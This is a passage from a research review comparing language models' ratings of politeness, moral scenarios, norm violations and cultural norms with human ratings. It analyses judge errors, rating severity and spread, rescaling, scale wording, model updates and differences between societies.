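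Li and colleagues attribute the judge's lower accuracy on the feedback to its having less information than the people who labelled it. The labellers knew the speaker's true opinion, rated from 0 to 3 hearts. If a speaker who privately gave a recital 0 hearts said "It was interesting", they could recognise an evasion and label it off-record. The judge saw only the sentence, which looks like a plain opinion. It labelled 11 of the 14 off-record items as direct.

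This explanation is convincing for the off-record items, but they account for only 13 of the judge's 40 errors. Without those items, its accuracy on the feedback rises only to 78%, compared with 97% on the rewrites. In most of the other errors, the judge labelled positive or negative politeness as direct. Different definitions may partly explain this. Zhao and Hawkins labelled particular words and phrases, so a word of praise could count as positive politeness. The judge's instructions were to work out what the speaker was doing and then decide how openly they did it, so "It was wonderful" could reasonably count as a direct statement.

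The errors would badly distort a summary of the feedback, whatever their cause. The judge labelled 47% of the items as direct, while people labelled 23% as direct. It found every item that people had labelled direct, but people agreed with only about half of its direct labels. Li and colleagues then used the judge on 1,429 messages from other games, and it labelled 88% of them as direct. They caution that off-record messages may be more common than the 3% it found. By the same reasoning, the 88% may be too high.

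A company that wants to rate its emails could make the same mistake by testing a model on openly rude and openly courteous emails, getting excellent results, and then using it on messages like "I see the report still isn't in the folder." To avoid this, it should include many indirect messages in its test and report the model's accuracy on them separately. The tests by Li and colleagues contain too few indirect messages to measure that accuracy precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 0% to 34% for finding 1 of 14, and 30% to 93% for finding 6 of 9.

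The company should also decide whose view counts as correct. Labels for what a writer intended should come from people who know the writer's opinion, while labels for how an email will come across should come from people who know only as much as the recipient. By the second standard, the judge's result of 1 out of 14 may be less of a failure, because the friend who hears "It was interesting" isn't shown the hearts either. But a real recipient often has a lot of information that the judge lacks, such as how the speaker usually talks and what happened last week.

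### Other languages and language learners

In Korean, verb endings mark how formal and respectful a sentence is. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of voice assistants for cars, tested whether language models could tell if an assistant was using the right level. The models often confused two neighbouring polite styles, *haeyo* and the more formal *hapsyo*. Their agreement with human labels was 0.69, and adding a simple program that checks the endings raised it to 0.94.

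A fixed rule helps here because Korean grammar marks part of a sentence's politeness in its spelling. The rule can check whether a sentence uses the chosen style, but not whether that style suits the listener or whether the sentence is rude in some other way. English has few comparable markers, and even "please" is unreliable because it can appear in an order and be absent from a kind sentence.

In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) compared how native speakers and language models judge the writers of Japanese emails. Learners of Japanese wrote emails asking for a recommendation letter, asking for a deadline extension or declining a request. Native speakers rewrote each email, keeping the content but changing the wording. Each of 1,536 native speakers then read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on nine statements,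 which the researchers grouped into competence, warmth and fluency. Six language models rated the emails on the same statements.

The warmth score averages how approachable, trustworthy and considerate the writer seems, which is close to politeness but not the same. People rated the learners 0.49 points lower than the native writers on warmth, 0.57 lower on competence and 1.11 lower on fluency. All six models also rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4's gap was close to the human one on fluency (0.95) and slightly larger on competence (0.62). Its gap on warmth was about 0.22, less than half the human one, and none of the six models matched people on warmth.

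Orita and colleagues suggest that models judge mostly from the form of the text, which is enough to detect clumsy grammar and infer competence from it. People may also react to the writer as a foreigner, which would lower their warmth ratings more than the wording alone would explain. As further evidence, they note that the models' ratings varied with the learner's native language, while people's did not vary significantly. This comparison is weaker than it looks because each email had only about four human raters, whose disagreements could hide a real difference, whereas each model gave one repeatable rating per email.

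Whether a model should match human ratings depends on how the ratings will be used. A model that matched people perfectly would reproduce their full penalty against learners, which would be right for a study of how native speakers react to such emails but harmful in a tool that screens job applicants. The models' smaller warmth gap would make the study less accurate, and it doesn't make the tool fair, because every model still penalised the learners.

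Results for speech are similarly mixed. *AI-Based L2 Pragmatic Speaking Assessment* compared ChatGPT-5 with five trained raters at scoring spoken tasks, which tested whether 50 learners of English could use language suited to the situation. The model scored more consistently than the raters, but its estimates of the learners' ability correlated only moderately with the raters' estimates.

### Writing politely and rating politeness

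Zhao and Hawkins ran two experiments on how language models write tactful replies, not on how well they judge tact. In each scenario, someone asks for an opinion on their work. The speaker who answers has a true opinion of between 0 and 3 hearts and wants to be informative, kind or both. Some scenarios gave the models no such goal.

In the first experiment, the researchers had models choose from eight replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible", and compared their choices with those people had made in an earlier study. The rank correlation was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.67 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. All of these models are now old. When the performance was poor and the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind, both people and Llama-3.3-70B preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". But a model usually gave the same reply each time,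 whereas people's choices varied.

Zhao and Hawkins conclude that the models matched people better when the goal was to be kind than when it was to inform, and that they sometimes softened criticism that people would have stated plainly. The evidence for the first conclusion depends on which correlation is used. For Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary correlation with people's choices was higher for kindness (0.88) than for information (0.70), but the rank correlation was lower for kindness (0.58) than for information (0.77).

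In the second experiment, 156 people and three large models wrote their own replies. Another 156 people compared pairs of replies and preferred the model's to the human's 66% of the time. As the speaker's opinion improved, people used less negative politeness and more praise and friendliness. The models' replies also became warmer, but they still contained hedges even when the speaker loved the performance. Zhao and Hawkins warn that this could mislead listeners. For example, someone who hears that their analysis "seems reasonably sound" may suspect a problem with it.

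To find these patterns, Zhao and Hawkins had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the strategies in all 1,248 replies, then checked every label by hand. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical, to measure how much the mix of strategies differed between sets of labels. With the corrected labels, the divergence between human and model replies was 0.023. The divergence between the corrected labels and the models' original ones was 0.026 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.073 for GPT-4.1. Correcting the labels therefore changed the mix of strategies at least as much as human and model replies differed. Labelling errors that affected human and model replies equally might not have changed the conclusion, but the researchers had to check the labels to know that.

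The corrected labels are also imperfect. The researchers describe them as one reasonable interpretation, and they kept the models' labels where it was unclear whether a word marked politeness. A different group of people might therefore have judged some of the answers counted as errors in the test by Li and colleagues to be correct.

The writing experiments show that the models had learned a lot about how wording fits a situation. When people compared a model's reply written for the speaker's actual opinion with one it had written for a different opinion, they preferred the first 76% of the time. For replies written by people, the figure was 71%.

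But the writing task supplies information that a rating task leaves out. The models knew the speaker's opinion and usually the goal, and had to find suitable words. A judge gets the words and has to infer the opinion and goal, even though speakers with many different opinions can use the same sentence. The writer also never has to decide whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4. And people's preference for a model's reply doesn't show that the model could have predicted that preference.

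We can't predict from a model's overuse of hedging which way its ratings will be wrong. A model that hedges by habit might rate unhedged emails as ruder than people do, or it might treat hedging as so ordinary that it underrates the politeness of writers who hedge. The hedging may also come from training in how an assistant should talk and have no effect on the model's estimates of what people think.

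The habit isn't universal. In the Werewolf games, the judge labelled only 2% of the agents' messages as negative politeness. It had missed about a third of the negative politeness items in the feedback, but correcting for the same miss rate here would raise the share to only about 3%. The agents ran on a different model and were arguing about whom to eliminate, so either the model or the situation could explain the difference.

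A model may also notice politeness without responding to it. When Li and colleagues rewrote one player's messages to be uniformly direct or uniformly friendly, the other agents' trust scores changed at most about 0.01 points more, on a 10-point scale, than they did in replays without rewriting. Human labellers had recognised both styles in at least 92% of the test rewrites. To find out whether a model can rate politeness, researchers have to ask it for ratings and compare them with people's ratings of the same messages. Zhao and Hawkins propose a similar test for their own replies, with models as the evaluators.

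## Differences in severity, spread and use of the scale

When researchers compare models' ratings with people's, they often find nearly the same ranking but different numbers. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between a model's ratings and the consensus ratings, splits exactly into three parts:

mean squared error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × (model's spread) × (people's spread) × (1 − *r*)

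Spread is the standard deviation across items, and *r* is the correlation. The difference in averages is large when a model is too harsh on everything, and the difference in spreads is large when it rates good items too high and bad items too low. Neither fault lowers the correlation, so a high *r* doesn't show that the errors are small.

### Harsher and milder models

Language models can differ widely in how severely they grade essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The models' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. The standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the models as among trained human raters.

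Language models can rank people in nearly the same order but differ in how severely they rate them. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, asked 34 models to rate how likeable and approachable the people in 12 invented student profiles seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.95, yet the most lenient model's average rating was 5.09 and the harshest model's was 3.87.

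Models are not generally harsher than people. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 727 Americans on 144 moral scenarios, rated from −4 to 4. GPT-3.5 was about 0.4 points harsher than the human raters on the older half of the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B were not significantly harsher or more lenient.

### Expected reactions to norm violations

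A model can judge an act about as severely as people do and still expect too much punishment for it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Right and Wrong* with NormReact, a dataset of 450 norm violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear, adapted from Social Chemistry 101. Each of 871 American raters read three violations and chose how observers would and should react. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, informing an authority and staying away. The observers were close ties (family and close friends), weak ties (such as coworkers and acquaintances) or strangers. Six models answered the same questions: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models.

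People expected strangers to feel more anger, contempt and disgust than close ties would, but to do less about it. They expected confrontation from close ties in 35% of cases and from strangers in 8%. The models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, although the three large models and one of the open models shifted towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

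Rai and colleagues then reduced the task to predicting whether an observer would impose any sanction, and scored the models with F1, which rewards both finding real cases and avoiding false ones. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of the F1 for always predicting a sanction, counting every human answer other than "do nothing" as a sanction.

| Observer | People expecting no action | Models' average F1 | F1 of always predicting a sanction |
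|---|---|---|---|
| Close ties | 22% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Weak ties | 38% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Strangers | 60% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The rule's score falls almost as much as the models' scores, because F1 drops when the target category becomes rarer. The decline from 0.80 to 0.48 is therefore weak evidence that the models understand strangers less well than friends. The direct comparison of predicted and expected reactions is better evidence of a punitive tendency. The F1 figures are also uncertain, since another passage of the paper gives 0.69 for close ties and 0.56 for weak ties in what appears to be the same condition.

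For a human baseline, Rai and colleagues compared each rater's answer with the majority answer of the others who rated that scenario. They report that people missed sanctions about as often as they wrongly predicted them, but they give no F1 score for people in the text, so it's hard to say how far the models fall short. The labels are also noisy. Each scenario had at least three raters. With 871 people rating three scenarios each, the average was just under six raters per scenario, or about three for each of its two versions, one with a man and one with a woman. When a scenario has only three raters, each is compared with the "majority" of two others, who may disagree.

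Models can also make opposite errors that the average doesn't show. In predicting strangers' emotional reactions, Claude Opus 4.5 found 73% of the positive cases, and 80% of its positive answers were right. Llama 4 Scout found 96%, but only 69% of its positive answers were right. Their F1 scores are similar, at 0.76 and 0.80, even though Llama would condemn acts far more readily. When judging the acts themselves, the open models rated the violations as more wrong than people did, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave ratings close to people's, and Claude rated the violations as less wrong.

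Rai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three causes of the models' punitive tendency: training text that contains more outrage than everyday restraint, later training that rewards decisive answers, and safety policies that favour open condemnation. They also point out that people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. Real strangers may therefore intervene even less often than the human raters expected.

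### Ratings that are too extreme or too alike

Mahmud and colleagues also had 14 of their models and 198 people rate six short employee profiles, two designed to be attractive, two mixed and two unattractive. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, but a correlation that high is easier to reach with only six profiles in three clearly separated tiers. The models rated the attractive profiles 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than people did and the unattractive ones 0.5 to 0.6 points lower.

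Compression is the ratio of the spread in a model's estimates to the spread in human ratings, and a value below 1 means that the model makes cases look too alike. In one version of the profiles, the gap between the top and bottom tiers averaged 4.01 points across 14 models and was 2.78 for people. The ratio is 1.44, so on average these models exaggerated the differences. In the earlier test of 34 models, the standard deviation of a single model's ratings ranged from 1.10 to 2.41, so a user can't assume that a particular model exaggerates by this much, or at all.

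Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar result for moral judgements. Matthew Grizzard's team compared two older OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models rated good and neutral acts higher, and bad acts lower, than people did. Their ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60.

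Of the models Dillion and colleagues tested, GPT-5 correlated most strongly with people's ratings (0.97), but Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error (0.57, against 1.00 for GPT-5). GPT-5's average rating was almost exactly right, so severity can't explain its error. Correcting its ratings with the best-fitting straight line would leave an error of (1 − *r*²) times the variance of the consensus ratings. That would be about 0.53 even if the variance were 9, which would require most scenarios to be near the ends of the scale. So roughly half of GPT-5's error, or more, came from the wrong spread of ratings.

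The same model can exaggerate differences in people's ratings of one quality and understate them for another. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) asked 217 British participants and 12 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how formal tweets were and how careful their writers seemed. The tweets came in 70 pairs that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". On average, unconventional spelling lowered people's carefulness ratings by 42 points and GPT-5's by 62. It lowered people's formality ratings by 44 points and GPT-5's by 38.

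GPT-5's average rank correlation with people across the three questions was 0.845. But a model can achieve much of this correlation just by telling conventional from unconventional spelling. When Nguyen and Rosseel gave every unconventional tweet a random score of 0 or 1 and every conventional one 99 or 100, the correlation was 0.717. They therefore also correlated the differences in score within each pair of tweets, which measure how much a particular spelling changes the impression. GPT-5's correlation fell to 0.524, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.825 to 0.414. People also agreed less about the differences. A single participant's differences correlated with the average of the others at only 0.25 to 0.42, depending on the question. The models had an advantage over individual participants because the researchers averaged about 20 replies from each model before computing its correlation.

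### Favourite numbers

Models often reuse a few numbers. In the test with 555 everyday scenarios, Strimling and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at 1.25, 2.35, 3.25, 4.25, 6.75, 7.85 and 8.75. Each estimate was the average of five replies, so the model must usually have given the same number all five times. The wide gap between 4.25 and 6.75 is in the middle of the scale, where users most need fine distinctions. If the model used only these values, its estimate for a scenario with a consensus of 5.5 would be at least 1.25 points off.

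Most of GPT-5's formality and carefulness ratings in the spelling study were multiples of 5, and Llama 3.1's were all multiples of 10. Part of the reason may be that the models had to write a number, while people moved a slider. Nguyen and Rosseel suggest testing whether people who have to type their ratings also prefer round numbers.

Rounding alone does little harm. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, rounding them to the nearest 10 changes them by 2.5 points on average. Giving the same score to items that people see as quite different does more harm. Grizzard's team found that one model used only nine different scores for 60 situations and the other used 16. The human averages had 57 different values, partly because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere on the scale.

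Computing the mean from the model's probabilities for each digit can break some of these ties, but not if the model puts nearly all its probability on the same digit for both items.

### What rescaling can and cannot correct

If people have rated some of the items, we can fit a straight line that converts the model's ratings into estimates of the consensus. The table shows this conversion for the average ratings from Mahmud and colleagues, based on the version of the profiles with swapped names and pronouns. The estimated consensus is 1.31 + 0.69 × the model's rating.

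| Profiles | People | Models | Models after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 | 5.61 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 | 2.84 |

Rescaling cuts the mean absolute error from 0.45 to 0.07. The multiplier of 0.69 shrinks the exaggerated spread, and the constant of 1.31 returns the ratings to the right level. A line fitted to only three points will nearly always fit them well, so a proper test would apply it to profiles not used to fit it.

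Rescaling a model's ratings with a straight line or curve that always rises can't correct the order of items the model ranked wrongly. For example, people found a profile called Thea more attractive than one called Arjun, while the models rated Arjun higher. GPT-4.5 also rated reading on a downtown sidewalk far above waving to a friend in one's own room, but people ranked them the other way round. If two items received the same rating from the model, no formula based only on that rating can separate them.

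Errors that depend on the type of item need a separate correction for each type. GPT-5's carefulness ratings would have to be narrowed in spread and its formality ratings widened. In NormReact, a correction that suited close ties would be wrong for strangers. Each extra correction needs its own human ratings, and researchers have to suspect that errors differ by type before they can check for it.

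Sunkavalli nevertheless found that rescaling needed only 30 to 100 essays with human scores to remove most of the error it could correct. In the worst case, it cut the share of wrongful fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. The correlations with human scores stayed at 0.47 to 0.56 because a straight-line correction doesn't change them. Even a perfectly fitted line would therefore leave 69% to 78% of the variance in the human scores unexplained.

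When the correlation is weak, rescaling also leaves the ratings too close to their average. The line that minimises squared error produces ratings whose spread is *r* times that of the consensus, so if *r* is 0.5, they vary only half as much as the consensus does. Their average is right, but a company that counted the emails rated 4 or more would usually get the wrong share. Matching the spread exactly would avoid this but make the individual ratings less accurate.

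### Question wording and scale format

A correction is valid only for the question it was fitted to. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five current models score political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales that differed in length, use of decimals and use of negative numbers. When all scores were converted to a range from 0 to 1, changing one feature of the scale moved a score by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of texts into a different third of the range.

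Some of this movement is unavoidable, because even a perfectly consistent rater who switched from decimals to a three-point scale would have to round. If scores are evenly spread, this rounding moves them by 0.125 on average, and the models' scores moved by 0.146. With 21 points, rounding accounts for only about 0.01, but the models' scores still moved by 0.078.

Toxicity, the task closest to rating offensiveness, was the least stable, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category. Negative numbers on the scale had the largest effect. On a scale from −5 to 5, the models appeared to use 0 to mean "not toxic", although the instructions gave that meaning to −5. For qualities that range from absent to strong, Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers, whose lowest point means the quality is absent. By the same reasoning, a scale with negative numbers may suit politeness better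 than offensiveness, because politeness has an opposite, rudeness. Detailed scoring criteria didn't make the scores more stable.

Their main comparison shows that the scales disagree, but not which is closest to human judgement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), whose tasks included toxicity and moral choices, found that people and models agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. Nguyen and Rosseel found almost no difference between a scale from 1 to 5 and one from 0 to 100, but they compared correlations, which wouldn't reveal a change in severity.

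The order of the answer options can also matter. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the response scale moved a model's average answers to survey questions by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1. The model had only 3.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) asked models about moral statements with 7 meaning "strongly agree" and again with 7 meaning "strongly disagree", then averaged the results. For example, if a model's true answer is 4 but it answers half a point too high, it gives 4.5 both times. The second answer converts to 3.5 on the original scale, so the average is 4.

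Models can also favor one answer to yes-or-no questions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that models tended to answer "no" to moral questions, while *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites earlier work on a slight preference for "yes". Since the direction isn't predictable, a user could ask both whether an email is polite and whether it is rude.

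There is less evidence on the wording of the instructions. In the spelling study, showing the two tweets together instead of separately raised GPT-5's correlation with people from 0.654 to 0.845. People had also seen the tweets in pairs, so the improvement may have come from giving the model the same task as the raters. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the order of the models from harshest to mildest hardly changed for Portuguese essays (a rank agreement of 0.89, where 1 is identical) but changed considerably for English ones (0.56). Rai and colleagues didn't test other wordings, but they expect their results to hold because the errors changed systematically with social distance.

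A change in an item's meaning should change its rating, and Dillion and colleagues report better results on this than Schröder and colleagues did in their experiment with the elderly mosquito. People found the rewritten scenarios in that earlier experiment more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. The models' error was 1.08 points larger on the rewrites, but after allowing for confusion and disagreement the difference fell to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. With just 30 pairs, this doesn't show that the gap disappeared. Dillion and colleagues provide stronger evidence with 72 clearer rewrites, on which the models' average error was only 0.08 points larger than on the originals.

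### Model updates

Ratings can change when a provider changes its model, even if the question and scale stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched models between two years could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

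Updates to a rating system can change its scores. *Hatevolution* (2025) cites a 2023 study which found that updates had made toxicity scores from Perspective API, a widely used rating service, unreliable over time. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which two tests of ChatGPT-5 under the same name, two months apart, showed that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The experiment didn't measure social ratings, but the provider could redirect the name to a new version, which would affect those ratings too.

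Providers also withdraw models, sometimes without notice, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns. One of Sunkavalli's 12 models became unavailable during the study. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) returned to four previously audited models and found only one still available under the same name. A user can avoid this by keeping a downloaded copy of an open model. Otherwise, the user can at least have each new version rate a fixed set of items that people have already rated, then refit the correction.

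Strimling and colleagues collected GPT-4.5's ratings between 5 and 13 May 2025, and OpenAI retired the model that summer. Others can reanalyse the public ratings data, but nobody can generate the ratings again, try a different wording or test the model on new scenarios. GPT-5 made larger errors on average on the same scenarios, so it is not an equivalent replacement.

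## Differences between societies

Most of the ratings discussed so far came from people in the United States. A company with offices in several countries also needs to know whether a model's ratings reflect the differences between those countries' norms. High accuracy within each country doesn't show this, because people in most places agree about most everyday behaviour. A model could give identical ratings for Brazil and Japan and still be roughly accurate for both.

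### A survey of 90 societies

The main evidence comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed more than 25,000 people between July 2023 and May 2024. Each of its 150 scenarios pairs a behaviour, such as arguing, eating or flirting, with a situation, such as a funeral, a job interview or a bus. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that each participant rated a random selection of the scenarios, and that the researchers coded the ratings from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The average for one scenario in one society is typically based on 54 ratings. The surveys in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait left out kissing, and the one in Kuwait also left out flirting.

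The samples don't represent whole populations. Local teams recruited people through email, social media and survey companies, and students made up 70% of the average society's sample. Eriksson and colleagues, who used the survey to test language models, found that the averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for everyone. They also found that the samples' average belief in God correlated at 0.85 with results from nationally representative surveys, and their average views on divorce, abortion and homosexuality correlated at 0.73. The survey therefore captures real differences between societies, but some of the differences may reflect whom each team recruited. Models can't predict those differences, so every model looks somewhat less accurate than it is.

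### The size and the pattern of differences

A model can misjudge how much societies differ and which ones are stricter. Compression, calculated here from the spread across societies, measures the error in the size of the differences. To measure how well the model captures which societies are stricter, we use the correlation across societies, calculated separately for each scenario. The table shows an invented scenario, singing on a bus, in three countries.

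| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Model 1 ranks the countries correctly but underestimates the differences between them. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right but reverses the order. Model 3 does badly on both measures but could still look accurate within each country. If people in all three countries rated talking at a party at 2 and shouting at a funeral at −2, and Model 3 predicted both ratings exactly, its estimates across the three scenarios would correlate at 0.95 or higher with the survey in every country, because the large gaps between scenarios would outweigh the errors about singing on a bus.

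In the real survey, too, societies rank the scenarios in a similar order and give each one fairly similar ratings.

### Results for four models

Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give, five times for each scenario and society. They first looked for patterns in GPT-5's results. They then preregistered two predictions for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recording the predictions and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. The models would underestimate the differences between societies, and would identify their pattern better for behaviour that people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models. The other findings are exploratory and need more caution.

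| Model | Compression between societies | Mean correlation across societies | Mean correlation within a society | Mean absolute error within a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. Small samples add some noise to those averages, but allowing for it raises the ratio of model to survey variation only to 0.47–0.54, and the correlations only to 0.26–0.40. Within a society, the models' ratings of the 150 scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's, so the smaller variation between societies isn't simply due to the models rarely using the ends of the scale.

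If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that a model picks the stricter of two societies about 57% of the time, and a correlation of 0.33 means about 61%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Stretching a model's differences between societies to match the survey's would fix the compression but increase the errors. The best straight-line correction multiplies the differences by the correlation divided by the compression, which is roughly 0.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. So if Claude estimates that two societies are one point apart, the best guess is a gap of half a point. Claude's differences are already smaller than the real ones, but they go in the wrong direction often enough that shrinking them further reduces the errors.

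A rough calculation shows that the country-specific estimates add little. The standard deviation of the models' estimates across societies averaged 0.25 to 0.29 points, so the survey's must be around 0.6. A rule that gave every society the survey's worldwide average for each scenario would miss by about 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.5 points, which is less than the error of any of the four models. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the rule starts from human ratings, and rescaling could remove the part of the models' error that comes from rating too harshly and exaggerating differences between scenarios.

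### Vulgar and ordinary behaviour

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models.

Eriksson and colleagues measured vulgarity by how often people chose "vulgar", rather than "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", as the main problem that someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see with it. A larger share of "vulgar" answers predicted higher model accuracy, even after controlling for how much societies differed on each scenario (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54). Larger shares of the other two answers didn't predict higher accuracy.

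Their tentative explanation is that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, so the models' training data contains more about those differences. Many travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, for example, while few discuss where people read newspapers. But the survey covers only 15 behaviours, and a few of them account for most of the vulgar answers.

The survey's results suggest another possible reason. Societies that put individual freedom and care above tradition and purity are more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behaviour. A model could therefore do well on kissing by rating liberal societies as more permissive. This approach would be less useful for shouting or using a phone, because the same societies are relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, which works against their general permissiveness. Nobody has tested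 whether this explains the models' results.

### More and less developed societies

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's average offset, so that a model's general harshness wouldn't affect the comparison. They then compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, across the 85 societies that have a score.

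| Model | Correlation between development and error | Coefficient after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.52 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.66 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.77 | −0.17 |

The adjustment accounts for how far a society's pattern of ratings departs from the average of other societies and how widely its ratings vary across the 150 scenarios. The last column gives the change in error, in standard deviations, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in development when both features are held constant. Most of the relationship between development and error disappears, and what remains isn't statistically significant for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

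How closely the models match human ratings in a society depends most on how much people's average ratings vary across scenarios. The models exaggerate the gap between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so they make larger errors where those averages are close together, which is more common in less developed societies. The close averages may reflect real norms, but careless answers would also pull averages together, and the share of participants who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies.

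The adjustment doesn't rule out that the models learned less about Ethiopia than about Sweden, because development and variation across scenarios correlate at 0.71 and the analysis can't cleanly separate their effects. Whatever the cause, anyone using the estimates will get larger errors for less developed societies.

### Changing the country or language in the prompt

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' default answers to questions about values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but that naming another country in the prompt could reproduce meaningful cultural differences. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) later found that naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's real values.

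Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society. For three of the models, these default ratings were closest to the model's ratings for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States second. But when the default ratings were compared with the survey results from the 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness. A prompt that leaves out the country therefore gets ratings close to the model's ratings for the United States, which aren't the same as what Americans report. The differences are small, however, as the default ratings were on average only 0.19 to 0.30 points from the mean of the model's ratings for all 90 societies.

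Prompting in the local language helped a little when Eriksson and colleagues tried it with 30 scenarios in 16 societies. The mean absolute error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Compression improved more, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, where it went from 0.41 to 0.82. But Claude's correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so most of the added variation didn't match the real differences.

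Some of the added variation probably comes from the languages themselves. If a model gives milder ratings in Turkish than in German, Turkey and Germany will look different whatever it has learned about their norms. To check this, the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. GPT-5.4's compression rose from 0.36 to 0.75 when each country had its own language, but stayed at 0.36 on average when all four shared one of these languages. For Claude, more than half of the increase remained with a shared language, so this explanation fits Claude less well.

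Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison, because participants in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For each model, Eriksson and colleagues compared the estimated differences between the two societies with the differences in the survey. The slope relating the two would be 1 if the model reproduced the survey's differences and 0 if its estimates were unrelated to them. No model reproduced the differences between the two societies' norms, with slopes between −0.02 and 0.10 for English prompts and between −0.19 and 0.06 for Arabic ones.

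Bulté and Rigouts Terryn reached a similar conclusion about values in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). Naming a culture brought ten models' answers closer to people's than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English.

These results leave open whether the models lack cultural knowledge or fail to use it. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often give answers centred on the English-speaking world even when they write in another language, but give more local answers when the prompt states the cultural context. The prompts in the 90-society test already named the society, so missing context of this kind can't explain the poor results. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is, or using a scale from 0 to 100, didn't remove the compression.

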